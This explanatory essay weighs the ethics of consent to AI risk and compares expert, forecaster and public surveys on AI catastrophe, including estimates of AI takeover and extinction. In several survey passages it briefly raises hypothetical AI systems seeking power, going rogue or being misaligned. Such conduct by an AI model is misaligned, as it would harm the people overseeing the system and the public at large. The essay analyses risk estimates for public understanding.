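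Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected in the online discussion of Bostrom's paper that it leaves out what the patient wants. People want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of a larger moral question, and that a patient who makes her own decision can still use an analysis of the odds. Even a modest concern for later generations changes his results a great deal. When another reader reran the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations, the wait rose from eight months to 11 years, and people could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

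Other readers doubted that everyone would get the treatment. If only 1% of people did and the rest still had 40 years, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 53.6 years. The formula would then justify a 25% risk of extinction, although 99% of people would run that risk and gain nothing. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that AI could make people worse off than dead, for example as the permanent subjects of a cruel ruler.

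### Who agreed to the gamble?

Jones and Bostrom work out what would be best for people, but nobody has asked those people whether they accept the risk. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers first, whereas AI companies, Häggström argues, are risking eight billion lives without asking. He admits that AI might do far more good than saving five minutes, and that nobody knows the real probability of disaster.

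He also accepts that consent cannot work as it does in medicine, because no large project could go ahead if every person on Earth had a veto. He wants democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. In *Full speed ahead!*, he asks for agreement from at least a solid majority of the world's population and complains that Bostrom writes "not a word about consent".

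Even people willing to take some risk would have to agree on how much. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because 35 releases with a 2% risk each would make extinction more likely than not.

Supporters of rapid AI development can reply that the 60 million people who die in a year of waiting didn't consent either, and that a government that bans AI makes the choice for them. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks caution does no harm, but it does much less to justify a company that goes ahead on its own authority. Doctors may not test an untried drug on people without their consent, even if the results would save thousands of others. People who wait can also still decide to go ahead a year later, though that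 would be too late for those who had died by then.

If both choices kill people who did not agree to them, the objection about consent supports holding a vote more than it supports either side. Voters' interests would differ with age. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying in the next year, so waiting a year is good for her if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. For an 80-year-old, whose chance of dying is roughly 5%, the wait would have to cut the risk by about five points. Bostrom notes that people also care about their families, so the 80-year-old might vote to wait for her granddaughter's sake, and the granddaughter might vote to hurry for her grandmother's.

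## What experts, forecasters and the public expect

Researchers have asked experts and the public in many surveys how dangerous AI is, but most of the questions are about harm "from AI" and don't cover who or what would cause it. Someone who fears terrorists with chatbots can therefore give the same answer as someone who fears an AI takeover.

### Surveys that ask about people and AI separately

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023 among researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In it, 1,345 researchers rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The scenarios that most often drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern were false information such as deepfakes (86%), manipulation of public opinion (79%), dangerous groups making tools such as engineered viruses (73%),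 authoritarian rulers controlling their populations (73%), and worsening inequality (71%). None of these five involves an AI with aims of its own.

The researchers therefore took harm caused by people seriously, but they were not asked whether they found a scenario likely or merely terrible. Their answers therefore don't establish which risk they considered the main one, in any of the four senses of "main". A separate question covered which of 11 traits some leading AI systems would have by 2043, and the typical respondent considered only one, "take actions to attain power", less likely than not.

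In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to assess 24 AI risks for a newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. For five of the risks, the table shows the average chance experts gave of a catastrophe by 2030.

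| Risk | Who or what would cause the harm | If nobody adds precautions | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | People, AI or an accident | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | People using AI | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | Groups that own or control powerful AI | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | AI | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | Companies or states in a race | 16.6% | 7% |

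Weapons and cyberattacks are about four points ahead of misalignment, a gap too small to mean much, since the plausible range for weapons and cyberattacks alone runs from 15% to 27.5%. Experts also rated only the risks they knew about, so different people rated different risks. The risks overlap too, since an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong in either of the first two rows.

All the experts also chose the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation at 23.5%. Misalignment was not among the top five. This favours the claim that people are the greater danger, at least for the next five years, but only about a quarter of the experts chose even the top risk.

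"Catastrophe" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable harm that is hard to measure, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Hurricane Katrina exceeded the $100 billion threshold. An expert who expected a very expensive cyberattack but no deaths could therefore have given a high probability, yet Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions".

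The public also worries more about people. Anthropic (2026) ran and published a survey in which the polling company YouGov asked 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over about 20 possible harms in November and December 2025. The most common worries were job loss (64%), becoming unable to think without AI (56%) and misinformation (52%). More people worried about criminals, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue". But each of the 20 harms, including that one, worried at least a quarter of respondents. These figures include anyone who was at least "somewhat worried", so they measure how widespread each fear is, not how strong.

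### One question in three wordings

Grace and colleagues also asked about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Each researcher saw only one of three versions of the question.

| What would cause the disaster | Number of answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
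| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The first version of the question covers everything in the second. It also covers disasters that people cause using obedient AI, such as a plague made by terrorists or a permanent dictatorship. Its figure should therefore be higher, but it was lower, probably because the second version describes a particular way for things to go wrong, which makes disaster easier to imagine. Subtracting the second figure from the first to find the share of the risk that comes from people would give a negative number.

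Wording can change estimates far more than this. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other rare events as examples. AI researchers are more used to probabilities and may be less affected by wording, but a median of 5% is still not a precise measurement.

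Some respondents disliked the survey's questions. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism". Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. The survey shows that many researchers do not dismiss the danger, but it doesn't show how they think extinction could happen.

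### Superforecasters and experts

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 169-person tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. It brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, and rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Debate hardly brought the groups closer. Neither figure measures how much of the risk comes from people misusing AI.

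The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the answers for two possible futures. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030, the figures are 5% and 10%, and the typical expert attributes to AI about two-thirds of the risk this century of a catastrophe on that scale from any cause.

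This question does not divide the risk between people and AI either. A question about smaller disasters, which kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion, comes closer. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They ranked deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower, level with transport accidents. In the Delphi study, weapons were near the top. The difference may be because an ordinary software error could kill 50 people but would be much less likely to kill a million.

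If AI progress is rapid, the median expert on the panel sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight largest democratic economies will become authoritarian by 2040. The experts consider this danger from people more likely than mass death from AI. However, the figure covers every cause of authoritarian rule, so only part of it is due to AI.

Many of the same people expect AI to do good. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. In the 2023 survey, 68% of AI researchers considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

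### Hubinger's estimate

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, far higher than the panel's estimate. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert on the panel gave a 5% chance that a tenth of humanity would die by 2050. Carlsmith's 2022 total was also above 10%, but it covered the period to 2070 and included disasters other than extinction.

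Hubinger's estimate does concern AI itself. *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%* ("Anthropic researcher puts the chance of AI exterminating humanity in the next decade above 10%"), from the Chinese news site TMTPost, reports that he was giving a personal view, considers today's models low-risk, and worries mainly about superintelligence that arises when AI improves itself.

News reports differed on whether the number was conditional. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gave it without conditions, but Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, added "without proper safeguards". That condition would matter because, if there were an even chance of proper safeguards and they always worked, a 10% risk without them would be a 5% risk overall.

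Hubinger knows more than most people, from his job, about what Anthropic's models do and how far the safety work has got. But he is one person, and people who expect AI to be dangerous are more likely to choose his career. His estimate is good evidence that serious fear exists inside the companies, but much weaker evidence that the right number is 10% rather than 1% or 30%.

### Public opinion in autumn 2026

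*Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an October survey of more than 7,300 US adults in which overall feeling about AI was slightly negative, at 42 out of 100. Respondents expected AI to help the economy grow but not to create jobs. A low score might come from fear of unemployment, fraud or extinction, so it does not show whether respondents fear harm by people or harm by AI.

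AI researchers may have become more cautious since 2023. In a survey that year by Grace and colleagues, about 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, while 38% said faster progress would. More than half of the researchers in a newer survey, described in November, wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). The two surveys asked different questions, so the change in opinion may be smaller than it looks.

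In August 2026, Anthropic compared its staff's expectations of AI with the public's. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026) ("A study of differing expectations of AI progress by 2030"), gives the samples as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults. It also reports that the researchers put the answers into an economic model, which produced US growth in 2030 of 17.1% for the median staff member and 5.4% for the median adult.

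Sacher and colleagues asked about abilities and jobs, not catastrophe, so the gap does not show which group is more afraid. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups seem to disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, and less about the effects those capabilities would have.

### Nearly everyone underestimated AI

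Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened, which gives some idea of whose expectations to trust. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. Experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

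*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI reaches superintelligence during 2027, overestimated the pace of progress but came closer than most forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario described. They later raised the figure to 75%.

People who underestimated AI's abilities did not necessarily underestimate its dangers. An estimate of harm depends on how likely AI is to gain some ability by a certain date and how likely a disaster is if it does. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 saw a 20% chance that AI would be able to hack most companies by 2030, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it could. Her overall estimate was therefore 2%. Now suppose AI gains the ability early. If she was right about the chance of catastrophe, the risk is now 10%, five times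 her estimate. But if companies use the same AI to repair their software, and the true chance of catastrophe is only 1%, she overestimated the danger even though she underestimated AI's abilities.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts believe that rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely as slow progress does, so if they have underestimated how fast AI will progress, they should, by their own reasoning, raise their overall estimates. But although most forecasters were wrong about what AI could do, Todd points out that they correctly expected it to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. Faster progress also doesn't show whether the danger from people or the danger from AI will grow more, because a better model is both more useful to hackers and harder to control.

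In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The experts did better on AI progress, giving developments that later happened an average probability of 24.6%, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%. The experts were also more worried about extinction, and their better record on AI is some reason to take that worry more seriously. But predicting a test score three years ahead is a different skill from predicting extinction by 2100, so the results don't settle the matter. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute says it plans to check, once questions about 2030 have answers, whether the most accurate forecasters over five to eight years hold different views on long-term risks.

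### Who answers, and who gains

Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. Even with the question wording that produced the lowest figure, 41% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. The share among everyone contacted could range from 6%, if no nonrespondents would have given that answer, to 91%, if all of them would have. It is probably much closer to 41% than to either extreme, and a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size, but the result depends on nonrespondents being fairly similar to respondents. Grace and colleagues also found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates. They may have learned something that raised their estimates, or they may have thought about the risk because they were already worried.

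The way researchers recruit people can determine what a survey finds. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group recruited mostly through the posts and newsletter of AI Digest, a site about AI progress. These forecasters were mostly junior and expected a high risk of catastrophe. By contrast, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied scientists who had signed up for a special ChatGPT plan, and 98% of those who answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Scientists who had tried ChatGPT and found it useless would probably not have signed up. Two of the three researchers work at OpenAI, and the third is a paid contractor for the company.

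Many respondents also have something to gain. Staff at AI companies profit if investors believe that AI will soon do most work, and a warning that it could kill everyone advertises how powerful it is. Safety researchers get more funding when people fear AI. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Delphi study's experts included risk managers from large companies and staff of government safety institutes. Their jobs exist because AI is risky. Saeri and colleagues state that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but did not influence the results.

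Discarding every answer from someone with a stake in AI would also discard most of the knowledge. Anthropic's staff may expect rapid progress because they own shares or because they use models that the public has not seen, and readers cannot tell which from a survey. An answer deserves more trust when it goes against the interests of whoever gives or publishes it. In Anthropic's own poll, for example, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed.
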